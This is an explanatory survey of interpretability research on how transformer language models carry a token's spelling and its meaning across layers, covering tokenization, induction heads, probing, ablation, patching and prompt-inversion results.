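# Token-level and concept-level information in transformer language models

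## How a transformer represents the word it has just read

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers, which the network's layers revise in turn. The final version of the vector is used to make the prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what such networks compute from their weights and internal values, have put much effort into finding out what these vectors hold. For a word in the middle of a sentence, they hold at least the word's written form and its meaning in that sentence.

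*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) uses the word "boat" to illustrate the difference between concept-level and token-level information. A boat is a vehicle that floats on water, has sails or an engine, and usually carries people. The word "boat" is also a lowercase English word that starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". Relating "boat" to "water" requires the facts about the vehicle, while finding a rhyme depends mostly on the facts about the word.

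Token-level information is which tokens the model has read and how they are written, including spelling, case and language. Concept-level information is what a word or phrase means in context, whatever its spelling or language, so "boat", "BOAT" and the Spanish "barco" can all share it. Some facts fit neither definition well. A plural ending changes both a word's spelling and how many things it refers to, and rhyme depends on sound, which English spelling follows only loosely. Models do seem to pick up sound. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), cited by Feucht and colleagues, found evidence of phonetic information in Meta's Llama 3.2, which has no explicit access to how words sound.

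### Words and tokens

Before a transformer processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The transformer therefore receives numbers rather than letters. A token can be a whole word or a piece of one (a subword). Developers typically build the vocabulary before training by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, so that common words end up as one token and rarer words as several. Llama-2-7b, a 2023 Meta model often used in this research, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and Llama-3-8b has about 128,000.

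The merging follows frequency and ignores meaning, so words can be split in odd places. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which the Llama-2-7b tokenizer splits into "_n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (the underscore stands for the space in front). Neither "north" nor "east" is among the tokens, and "he" and "astern" are words with unrelated meanings. Capitalization also affects the split, so "Hawaii" becomes two tokens and "hawaii" becomes four. A missing space can change it too. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, noticed that their tokenizer has a single token for "Ralph" with a space in front, but splits the name into "R" and "alph" after an opening quotation mark, where there is no space.

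One word can correspond to several different token sequences, and the same token sequence can have several meanings. In an example from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), the tokenizer splits "cardinals" into "card" and "inals", which together may refer to birds, Catholic clergy or a sports team. Neither token has any of these meanings by itself, and "inals" has no meaning at all. The model must therefore combine the tokens inside the network to represent the word's meaning, a process researchers call detokenization.

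### One position, layer by layer

When a transformer reads "boat" at the end of "She rowed the boat", it first looks up the vector for "boat" in an embedding matrix $W_E$, which contains one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. That vector, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7b, becomes the starting state $x_0$ at that position.

Because the token's embedding vector is the same in every text that contains the token, it tends to reflect the word's surface identity more than its similarity to other words in context. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which compares models' behaviour with the geometry of their hidden states, leaves out the embedding layer for this reason. At this stage, the position holds the token's identity and whatever general associations training has built into its vector, but no information from the preceding words, "She rowed the".

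Then come the layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7b and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions, and in models of this type only from earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that processes the vector at one position without any input from the rest. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so after $L$ layers the state is

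$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

where $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP of layer $\ell$ at this position. (The formula leaves out normalization, a rescaling step.) Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. The hidden state after a given layer is simply the sum as it stands at that point.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the last hidden state into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. With no layers, the model would compute the logits by applying $W_U W_E$ to the current token, and it could at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". Deep transformers keep this direct path from embedding to output alongside everything the layers add.

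Because layers only add, anything a layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads remove information this way. They had reason to expect this because space in the stream is scarce. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as there are dimensions could already have written to the stream. Two kinds of information can still share the stream without interfering if they occupy different subspaces, meaning different sets of directions in the vector space. The architecture alone does not determine whether spelling and meaning do this, so it has to be tested empirically.

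### Where a head attends and what it copies

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. For one head, with $x_j$ the state at position $j$, the output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j$$

$A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of position $j$ in what arrives at position $i$. To compute it, the head multiplies the state at $i$ by a query matrix $W_Q$ and the state at $j$ by a key matrix $W_K$, takes the dot product of the two results, and applies softmax so that the weights for position $i$ sum to one. This QK part of the head determines where it attends. The OV matrix, $W_O W_V$, is the product of the output and value weights, and it determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues write the head as $h(x) = (A \otimes W_O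 W_V) \cdot x$, where $A$ mixes across positions and $W_O W_V$ acts on each vector separately.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes heads in one-layer models that each raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Such a head must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at", because its OV matrix acts on "keep" alone and the current word affects only how strongly the head attends to "keep".

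An OV matrix also discards most of the directions in the hidden state. The value weights reduce the state to the head's own width, often 64 or 128 numbers, and the output weights expand it back to full length. Feucht and colleagues build on this property in *Vector Arithmetic*. Multiplying any hidden state by a head's OV matrix gives what that head would normally contribute from that state. If the matrix passes the directions that carry spelling and blocks those that carry meaning, the head copies spelling wherever it attends.

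Elhage and colleagues tested whether attention heads copy tokens by examining the eigenvectors of $M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$, the matrix for the full path from input token through the head to output logits. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only scales. If $Mv = \lambda v$ with a positive $\lambda$, the tokens that make up $v$ raise their own collective score. The group could be narrow, such as the different capitalizations of one word, or broad, such as every plural word or every token with a certain first letter. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree. They consider this strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy. In slightly larger models, they also saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which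 is clearly some form of copying even though the heads don't reproduce an exact token.

### The induction head

Researchers know one copying circuit, the induction head, especially well. If token A came before token B earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, the induction head raises the probability of B. Elhage and colleagues discovered and named it in two-layer models without MLPs, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed it through the training of 34 transformers.

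Suppose a text contains the word "waxwing" once, split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and the model has just read another "w" later on. Two attention heads in different layers now work together.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into every position some information about the token just before it. The position of the first "ax" therefore carries its own identity and also a record that "w" preceded it.
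2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "w". The query matches keys that record a preceding "w", so the head attends to the first "ax".
3. The head's OV matrix copies the identity of "ax" into the current position, and the unembedding turns that into a higher logit for "ax".

Once the model has produced "ax", the same steps yield "wing". One-layer models do not have this circuit because it requires the output of one head to shape the keys of another. The circuit works for any tokens A and B, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and increase that token's logit (copying). Using random tokens rules out a simpler head that attends to any earlier word that would plausibly come next. On ordinary text, an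 induction head makes "sat on the mat" more likely after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

Olsson and colleagues also argued that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to predict better as the text gets longer. The evidence is causal for small attention-only models, where removing the heads removes much of this ability, but mostly correlational for large models. They also suggested that an induction head in a large model might match and copy approximately, so that a French phrase earlier in the text could raise the probability of its English counterpart. They gave examples of heads behaving this way, including in translation, but no general proof of the mechanism. Feucht and colleagues later distinguished token induction heads, which copy the exact next token, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

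### Four ways to examine a hidden state

Every hidden state has the same length as the final one, so we can multiply a state from the middle of the network by $W_U$ and see which tokens score highest. This method is called the logit lens, and Elhage and colleagues credit it to the LessWrong user Nostalgebraist. The results often make sense, but early layers need not store information in a format that $W_U$ can decode, and in some models their results are gibberish.

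A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's hidden states while the model stays fixed. In *Token Erasure*, Feucht and colleagues used a sample of 428,000 tokens to train a separate linear probe for each layer and each target (the current token, the next one, or one of the three before). *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) uses probes to test for phonological properties. It probes the hidden state at the last token of a prompt and treats above-chance accuracy as a sign that the state encodes the property.

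Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many texts, to test what the model can no longer do without that component. For *The Dual-Route Model*, Feucht and colleagues averaged each head's output over 1,024 random documents and substituted that average at every token position. This removes only the part of the output specific to the current text. The average keeps the output's typical size and direction, so later layers still receive something close to their usual input.

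Activation patching takes an activation from one run of the model and inserts it into another. In the same paper, the first prompt contains a passage to copy and the second has random tokens in its place. The researchers insert one attention head's output from the first run into the second and measure how much the probability of the correct token rises. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) patches whole residual-stream vectors between paired stories. In one test, the question is about a character missing from the story, and the researchers check whether patching changes the answer from "unknown" to, say, "beer".

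A probe and the logit lens read the hidden state without changing it, so they can't show whether the model uses the information they find. Suppose the hidden state records the language of "boat" along some direction $u$, and no later weight in the network responds to $u$. A probe could read the language perfectly, but deleting everything along $u$ would not change the model's predictions. Cases like this are quite likely, because the token's identity enters the residual stream at the embedding and remains in the sum until something removes it. A probe may find it twenty layers later only because nothing has removed it. A probe can also learn information from its own training data. With enough examples, a probe that recovers only the identity of "boat" can memorize that it rhymes with "coat", whether or not the model represents sound.

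Showing that the model uses a piece of information requires changing that information and observing the output. If patching in the state for a different word changes the prediction accordingly, later layers must have used that state. Interventions can also mislead, mainly when the output doesn't change. A head may seem useless under ablation because another head performs the same function. Ablation also removes everything a head outputs, so a drop in accuracy can be traced to the head but not to a particular part of its output. Patching between two prompts that differ only in one respect, such as the language in which a word is written, narrows down which part matters.

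## Why the next token depends on both spelling and meaning

Feucht and colleagues begin *Vector Arithmetic* by claiming that a language model must represent both semantic and surface-level information about the current word to predict the next token. They illustrate the claim with "boat" but don't argue for it. Much of it follows from how language models learn, though "must" applies more narrowly than it seems to.

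### What a model loses by merging contexts

A language model's training loss at each position is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text. The best prediction is therefore the conditional distribution $P(X \mid C)$, where $X$ is the next token and $C$ is everything the model has read so far.

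Suppose the network turns each context $C$ into an internal summary $S$ and computes its prediction from $S$ alone. Two contexts with the same summary then get the same prediction. If their continuations differ, the model can do no better than predict a blend of the two, and the extra penalty is

$$H(X \mid S) - H(X \mid C) = I(X; C \mid S)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, the lowest average penalty a model can reach using the information after the bar. $I$ is the information about the next token that $C$ contains and $S$ does not. The extra penalty is zero only if contexts with the same summary have the same distribution over next tokens.

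Suppose that "She rented a" always continues with "flat", that "She rented an" always continues with "apartment", and that both are equally common. A model that tells the two contexts apart has zero loss at this position, while one that keeps only their shared meaning gives each word a probability of one half, which results in a loss of one bit.

English has many cases like this, where the form of the text determines the next token even though the meaning is the same. "Her clothes" takes "were" and "her clothing" takes "was". A headline that begins in capitals usually continues in capitals. A quotation has to repeat the original words, even if a paraphrase would mean the same thing. In a computer program, a variable named `num_boats` must keep that name, because `boat_count` means the same to a human reader but causes an error. The clearest case is a half-written word. After "_n", "ort" and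 "he", the next token of "northeastern" is "astern". A model that represented only the direction the writer meant could not predict this token, because the direction doesn't determine how the tokenizer split the word.

Meaning can also determine the next token when the spelling is the same. The word "cardinals" can precede "voted" in a report from the Vatican, "nested" in a book about birds and "scored" in a sports column. The word has the same two tokens each time, as long as the team's name isn't capitalized.

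In these cases, however, only the last word has the same form, and the model has to work out from the earlier words which cardinals the text is about. A network that kept every token would lose no information, so it needs meaning for computation rather than storage. In principle, a table of every possible context and its continuations could replace that computation, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{45}$ possible contexts of only ten tokens, and almost none of them occur in training. A model therefore has to treat new contexts like similar ones it has seen, and similarity in meaning is one of the main kinds it can use.

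### A toy language with two bits

A toy language makes it possible to calculate what each kind of information is worth. At every position, the context contains a form bit $F$ and a meaning bit $M$, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. At half the positions, the next token is a copy of $F$, and at the other half it is a copy of $M$. The context also shows which of the two applies. The penalties, in bits per token, depend on what the model keeps:

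| What the model keeps | Where form decides | Where meaning decides | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Form only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Meaning only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only whether the two bits are equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Discarding either bit raises the model's average loss by 0.5 bits per token. Over 100 tokens this adds up to 50 bits, so the model gives the correct text a probability about $10^{15}$ times lower than it would with both bits.

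In real text, form and meaning are closely related, since the letters of "boat" reveal most of what the word means. If $M$ equals $F$ nine times out of ten, a model that keeps only the form can usually infer the meaning, and the average penalty for losing $M$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.23 bits. The penalty reaches zero only if form always determines meaning, which it doesn't for "cardinals".

Since the context in the toy language shows which bit matters, a model could keep only $F$ where the next token depends on form and only $M$ where it depends on meaning. It would predict just as well without holding both bits at any position. So if each position were used only for its own prediction, the argument would not require any hidden state to contain both spelling and meaning.

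### What later positions need

Later positions in a transformer can also copy information from earlier ones, but only if the earlier hidden states contain it. At the end of "She rowed the boat", the next token is probably a full stop or a word like "across", and neither depends much on how "boat" is spelled. If the text returns to the boat three sentences later, the model may need the exact word. The hidden state at "boat" may therefore contain information that the model does not use to predict the token right after it.

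Training can produce such states because the penalty at position 30 depends, through attention, on what the network computed at position 10. Part of the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights, therefore changes the computation at position 10 to improve the prediction at position 30. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call the result "pre-caching", in which the model computes something at one position that is useless there but useful later. Their alternative explanation is "breadcrumbs", in which later positions reuse what the earlier position needed for its own prediction. To distinguish between the two, they trained "myopic" models by blocking the gradient from each position's penalty to earlier hidden states. Myopic models can still attend to earlier positions, but training does not adjust the computation at those positions to help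 later predictions.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which computing values early helps with later outputs. Each input is a random number $x_n$. At randomly chosen positions, the correct output is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten inputs, and elsewhere it is $x_n$ itself. When 30% of positions required the sum, a normally trained two-layer transformer had a loss of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic one and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Probes showed that the normal model had computed $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ after the first layer, although this value is never needed for the output at that position. The same happened when only 1% of positions required the sum.

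The effect was much smaller in English. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, on web text and reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model with no access to earlier positions reached 5.33, so the myopic model still got about 94% of the benefit of that access. Breadcrumbs account for most of what later positions use in a model of this size. In Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with size up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. All these experiments used sequences of 64 tokens, which are too short to show what a model stores for use a page later.

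In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for normal training and 3.29 for myopic training. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both, so the models could learn simple syntax from immediate prediction alone. But a two-layer circuit similar to an induction head did not form without pre-caching. This makes sense because an induction head relies on a record of the preceding token, which may be useful only when the text repeats itself. Neither group measured spelling and word meaning separately, so we can't tell from their results how much of each a model stores for later.

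A state may also contain information it doesn't need because of what Rofin and colleagues call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so in the toy language, weights that learn to extract $M$ where meaning determines the next token will tend to extract it where form does too. The researchers tested this idea on a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, where some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. The gradient from immediate prediction had no measurable effect on whether the model represented those squares, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both led the model to represent them. Probes could recover them better than chance, though less well than the squares that mattered. A model of the toy language could therefore in theory leave out $M$ where form determines the next token, but ordinary training does little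 to encourage this.

### How far "must" reaches

Many hidden states therefore probably hold both kinds of information, but they don't have to. A recurrent network, an older design that reads text one step at a time, carries all its information about the past in a single state, so it can predict as well as possible only if that state holds everything in the past that bears on the future. A transformer can look back at earlier positions instead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) argues that transformers therefore have no inherent incentive to compress the past into one compact state. Its method adds that incentive by also training the model to predict its own next hidden state from the current one and the next token. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adopts the method for the same reason.

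Even at one position, the information may not all be in one layer. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial sequences for which they could calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would know at each point. One process produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An ideal predictor moves among 36 states of knowledge about where it is in this cycle and which bits it has seen. Many of these states give the same prediction for the next token and differ only in their predictions for later ones. The researchers could not recover the 36 states from any single layer, but they could when they combined the residual stream values from all layers. In another process, where different states of knowledge do lead to different next-token predictions,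 the last layer was enough.

Failing to find spelling in one layer therefore doesn't refute the predictive argument. The last layer is a special case because only the unembedding uses its output. The state for "boat" there only has to produce the right logits, so it may no longer encode the word's own identity. How much of that identity remains by the last layer can only be determined by measurement.

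The argument is even weaker evidence about whether spelling and meaning are stored separately. In the toy language, a model could use one direction for $F$ and another for $M$, which takes two dimensions. It could also use four unrelated vectors, one for each combination of the two bits, which takes three dimensions. Later layers can compute the right token from either arrangement, and the penalty is zero in both cases.

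Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which arrangement training produces. They ran five independent hidden processes in parallel and merged their outputs into a single token at each step, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in activations, and the five processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. Wider models with ample room for all 242 dimensions also kept the processes separate. When the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes separate tracking less accurate, models still tracked the processes separately early in training, but expanded into more dimensions later if the noise was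 strong.

The models used separate subspaces even where this made their predictions worse, so the tendency must come from the architecture and training method rather than from what accurate prediction requires. This is some reason to expect separate subspaces in language models too. But the transformers were small, and the main experiment used processes that were independent by design, whereas a word's spelling and meaning nearly always occur together in English.

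### Adding concepts to the training target

Ordinary training rewards a model for working out meaning only as far as it helps predict the next token. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, added a second target. Their model, ConceptLM, averages the hidden states of four neighbouring tokens into one "concept". It splits this vector into segments and matches each segment to an entry in a learned codebook of 64 entries, which gives it a vocabulary of concepts. Extra layers predict the next concept as a weighted mix of codebook entries, and the model adds that prediction to its token-level hidden states before predicting the next token. Training combines the usual token loss with a loss for the predicted concept and another that keeps the codebooks close to the hidden states.

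The gains were fairly consistent but modest in the larger models. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on nine tasks rose from 43.9% to 45.1%. With two additional ordinary layers instead of the concept layers, accuracy was 43.5%. An earlier model with concept-level layers but no explicit concept target reached 45.0%, so the target may have contributed very little. When Liu and colleagues added the concept layers to Llama-3.1-8B and trained it further, it averaged 47.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 47.5% for the original model with the same further training.

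They also varied the losses in a 160-million-parameter model while keeping the architecture fixed. Average accuracy was 39.6% with the token loss alone and 40.3% with all three losses. Perplexity, a standard measure of next-token prediction in which lower is better, was 12.64 in both cases on one collection of web text and improved slightly with all three losses on three other test sets. Using the concept loss without the codebook loss made perplexity worse on all four. The additional losses helped somewhat on the tasks, but there is little sign that token prediction had been missing something important.

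A ConceptLM concept covers four tokens wherever they fall, so it can begin in the middle of one word and end in the middle of another. The hidden states it averages may carry spelling as well as meaning, so it also isn't a meaning in the sense of concept-level information. ConceptLM's gains may come simply from having a harder target that reaches several tokens ahead. Testing whether token prediction neglects meaning would require a target that stays the same when the wording changes, such as one shared by a sentence and its translation.

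## How much of the token's identity survives from layer to layer

The state for "boat" begins as the token's embedding and ends as a prediction of the next token. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, estimated how much of the token's identity remains at each layer and found that this depends on the training task. They trained transformers with the same design and data on one of three tasks: predicting the next token, translating, or filling in masked tokens. In the masked task, which Google used to train its 2018 model BERT, the model predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides of it.

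Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with 512 numbers, so the researchers simplified the vectors first. At each layer, they collected the states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors. They then estimated

$$I(T; K) = H(T) - H(T \mid K)$$

where $T$ is the token and $K$ is the number of the cluster its state falls into. If every cluster contains only one token, the cluster number reveals the token and the estimate equals $H(T)$, which is at most about 10 bits for 1,000 tokens. The more the clusters mix different tokens, the lower it gets.

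In the next-token model, the estimate fell from layer to layer. It fell less in the translation model, which still needs information about the source words in its final layer. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to produce the token at the same position. Voita and colleagues attribute the recovery to information from the surrounding words.

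In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) reported that tokens remain largely identifiable throughout BERT. They trained a map from each layer's hidden states back to the input embeddings, then checked whether the nearest embedding in the same sentence belonged to the correct token. With a linear map, it did for 93% of tokens even at the last layer. They also used gradients to measure how strongly each input token influences a state. The median share of the total influence that came from the position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. A state can therefore depend mostly on its context and still identify its token. The way states encode the token's identity also changes between layers, since a map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens when applied to layers 11 and 12.

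The two results conflict less than they seem to. BERT is a masked model, and Voita and colleagues saw token identity recover in masked models. The tests also differ in how strong a signal they need. Brunner and colleagues had to pick the right token from an average of 58 in the sentence, so a weak signal was enough. Clustering groups states by overall similarity, which hides small differences within a cluster even if they reliably indicate the token. Saying that identity "survives" can mean that the token is recoverable in principle, that a simple probe can recover it, or that later layers use it, and these need not all be true together.

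### Recovery in principle

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same state at their last token. A function with this property is injective. Their proof compares two prompts $s$ and $s'$ in a model with weights $\theta$, where $r(s;\theta)$ is the final state at the last token of $s$, and considers the squared distance

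$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

1. Every component of the model is a real-analytic function of the weights, a very smooth kind of function. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing in it.
2. To rule out that $h$ is zero everywhere, one set of weights that separates the two prompts is enough. For example, a head could attend almost entirely to the first token that differs and copy it to the last position.
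3. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the distribution of possible weights, but it cannot squash a region with volume into the thin set. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero after any finite number of steps.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, random initial weights from a continuous distribution, step sizes between 0 and 1, and smooth activation functions such as GELU. It fails if two tokens have exactly the same embedding. It also treats weights and states as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible texts than that at a length of about 3,900 tokens, so some long texts must share a state, though nobody may ever find such a pair.

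Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from the states at all its positions in one layer. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until the model produces the observed state, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. With GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Recovering a whole prompt from its last state alone should also be possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which tries to recover text from all the last-layer states of GPT-2, likewise treats the problem as having a unique answer that is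 hard to compute efficiently.

The theorem applies equally to an untrained model with random weights, so it can't tell us what training causes a model to keep.

### What a linear probe recovers

Suppose "boat" adds 1 to a state along some direction and "coat" subtracts 1, while the surrounding text adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. A probe that predicts the token from the sign is almost always right. If later layers cancel 99% of the token's contribution, each token shifts the state by only 0.01, and the same probe is right about 52% of the time. But the two states still differ, so anyone who knows exactly what the surrounding text contributed can subtract it and recover the token. SIPIT has this information because it runs the model on the text so far.

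Probes on recent models show an uneven loss of token identity across layers. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two sentence-embedding models to pick the current token from the whole vocabulary. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, dropped to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and then fell again near the end.

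The recovery can't have the same explanation as in a masked model, because earlier positions in a left-to-right model have no access to the current token and can provide at most a prediction of it. Much of the information the probe regains must have stayed at the position in a form that a linear probe couldn't read, so low accuracy in the middle layers doesn't mean that the model has discarded the token.

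Rizwan and colleagues also compared each sentence's state with those of a paraphrase and a distractor that had similar wording but a different meaning. The sentence's state was most often closer to the distractor's than to the paraphrase's in the same middle layers where the token probe did worst. So wording can strongly affect a state even in layers where individual tokens are hard to read from it.

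*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found a similar pattern for whole words. It probed 25 models for a word's lexeme (such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense). In English, the accuracy of linear probes for the lexeme started at 80–100% and fell in deeper layers, while accuracy for inflection stayed around 90–100%. In Turkish, accuracy for the lexeme fell from 95% to 25%.

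A lexeme probe could be measuring the meaning that forms like "walk" and "walked" share. To check, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Accuracy was about as high as for real lexemes, so the lexeme probes may also have recognized each word form and memorized its label. This suggests that the decline reflects a loss of readable word identity rather than of meaning. The comparison with inflection is less secure because there are far more lexemes than inflectional categories, and rare lexemes caused many of the errors.

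### Compression and phases across depth

Training may cause models to discard part of the input. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed the open model OLMo2 7B through its training and estimated how much information its states contained about the input and about the text to be predicted. Information about the text to be predicted increased first, and information about the input then decreased. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters compressed the input much less later in training.

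This doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem, because the estimate, like clustering, can miss small differences that still identify a token. It reduces each state to its direction and softly assigns it to a set of random reference points. It also averages over all layers, so it shows how the states change during training but doesn't show where in the network the loss occurs.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, looked at depth directly in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, they trained a linear map with an offset to turn the hidden state into the model's final prediction, and compared the directions that the map relies on most from one layer to the next. They found three phases:

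| Phase | Average share of layers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | Layers add candidates for the next token, and the states spread over more dimensions |
| Middle | 59% | The choice narrows without adding dimensions |
| Late | 21% | Layers write the chosen token in a form the unembedding can read |

The model's final prediction was already the top candidate at about 20% of positions at the start of the early phase and at 35% by the end of it, so for most of the network the state contains information about both the current token and candidates for the next one. Rizwan and colleagues found a low point for token identity around 40–60% of the way through the network, which is within the middle phase, and a final drop within the late phase. The two groups used different models, so the match is only suggestive.

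The number of dimensions can also drop without a loss of information. Li and Subramani found that a handful of directions accounted for nearly all the variation in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. This coincided with a few huge activation values, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Such values dominate measures of variation, but the smaller ones can still carry information.

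Models also appear to keep much information that they don't need to predict the next token. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models pictures and asked whether each contained a certain object. The best layer's hidden states revealed the colours and number of the background objects almost perfectly, although the question never mentioned them. The two highest final logits mostly reflected things that could change the answer, such as noise in the picture. The experiment concerns images rather than tokens, but the researchers note that residual streams generally tend to preserve information.

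### Neurons that subtract the token they detect

A token's identity can fade because other information obscures it, or because some component actively removes it, as Elhage and colleagues suspected. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) identifies neurons that appear to remove it in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

A search for token detectors covered the MLP neurons in the first half of each network. A token detector is a neuron that activates at least 95% of the time when one of at most five tokens appears, and these tokens account for at least 95% of its activations. The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather", with or without a space in front. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, which together cover over 10,000 tokens. The detectors in each layer mostly respond to tokens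 that those in the layer below do not.

When a neuron activates, it adds a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, scaled by the strength of the activation. Applying the logit lens to $w$ shows which tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses. The "weather" neuron promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, and suppresses "weather" itself. For more than 80% of the detectors, $w$ points away from the tokens that activate them.

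Voita and colleagues conclude that these neurons explicitly remove the current token. But a word rarely follows itself, so lowering the score of "weather" right after "weather" also improves the prediction. The two effects are hard to separate in OPT because it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output. The detectors also cover only about a fifth of the vocabulary and make up a tiny share of the model's more than two million MLP neurons. They show one way identity can fade, but we can't tell how much of the overall decline they cause without ablating them. Averages over all tokens also hide special cases, such as the last tokens of multi-token words, where Feucht and colleagues found an especially sharp loss in early layers.

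### Letters inside tokens

A model can identify a token without representing any of its letters. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) studied how models learn the letters anyway. Their probes predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. Half the test tokens do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Because longer tokens are more likely to contain any letter, they matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter. Accuracy was 84.0% for GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), 75.5% for GPT-2, and 66.7% for a small model they trained themselves.

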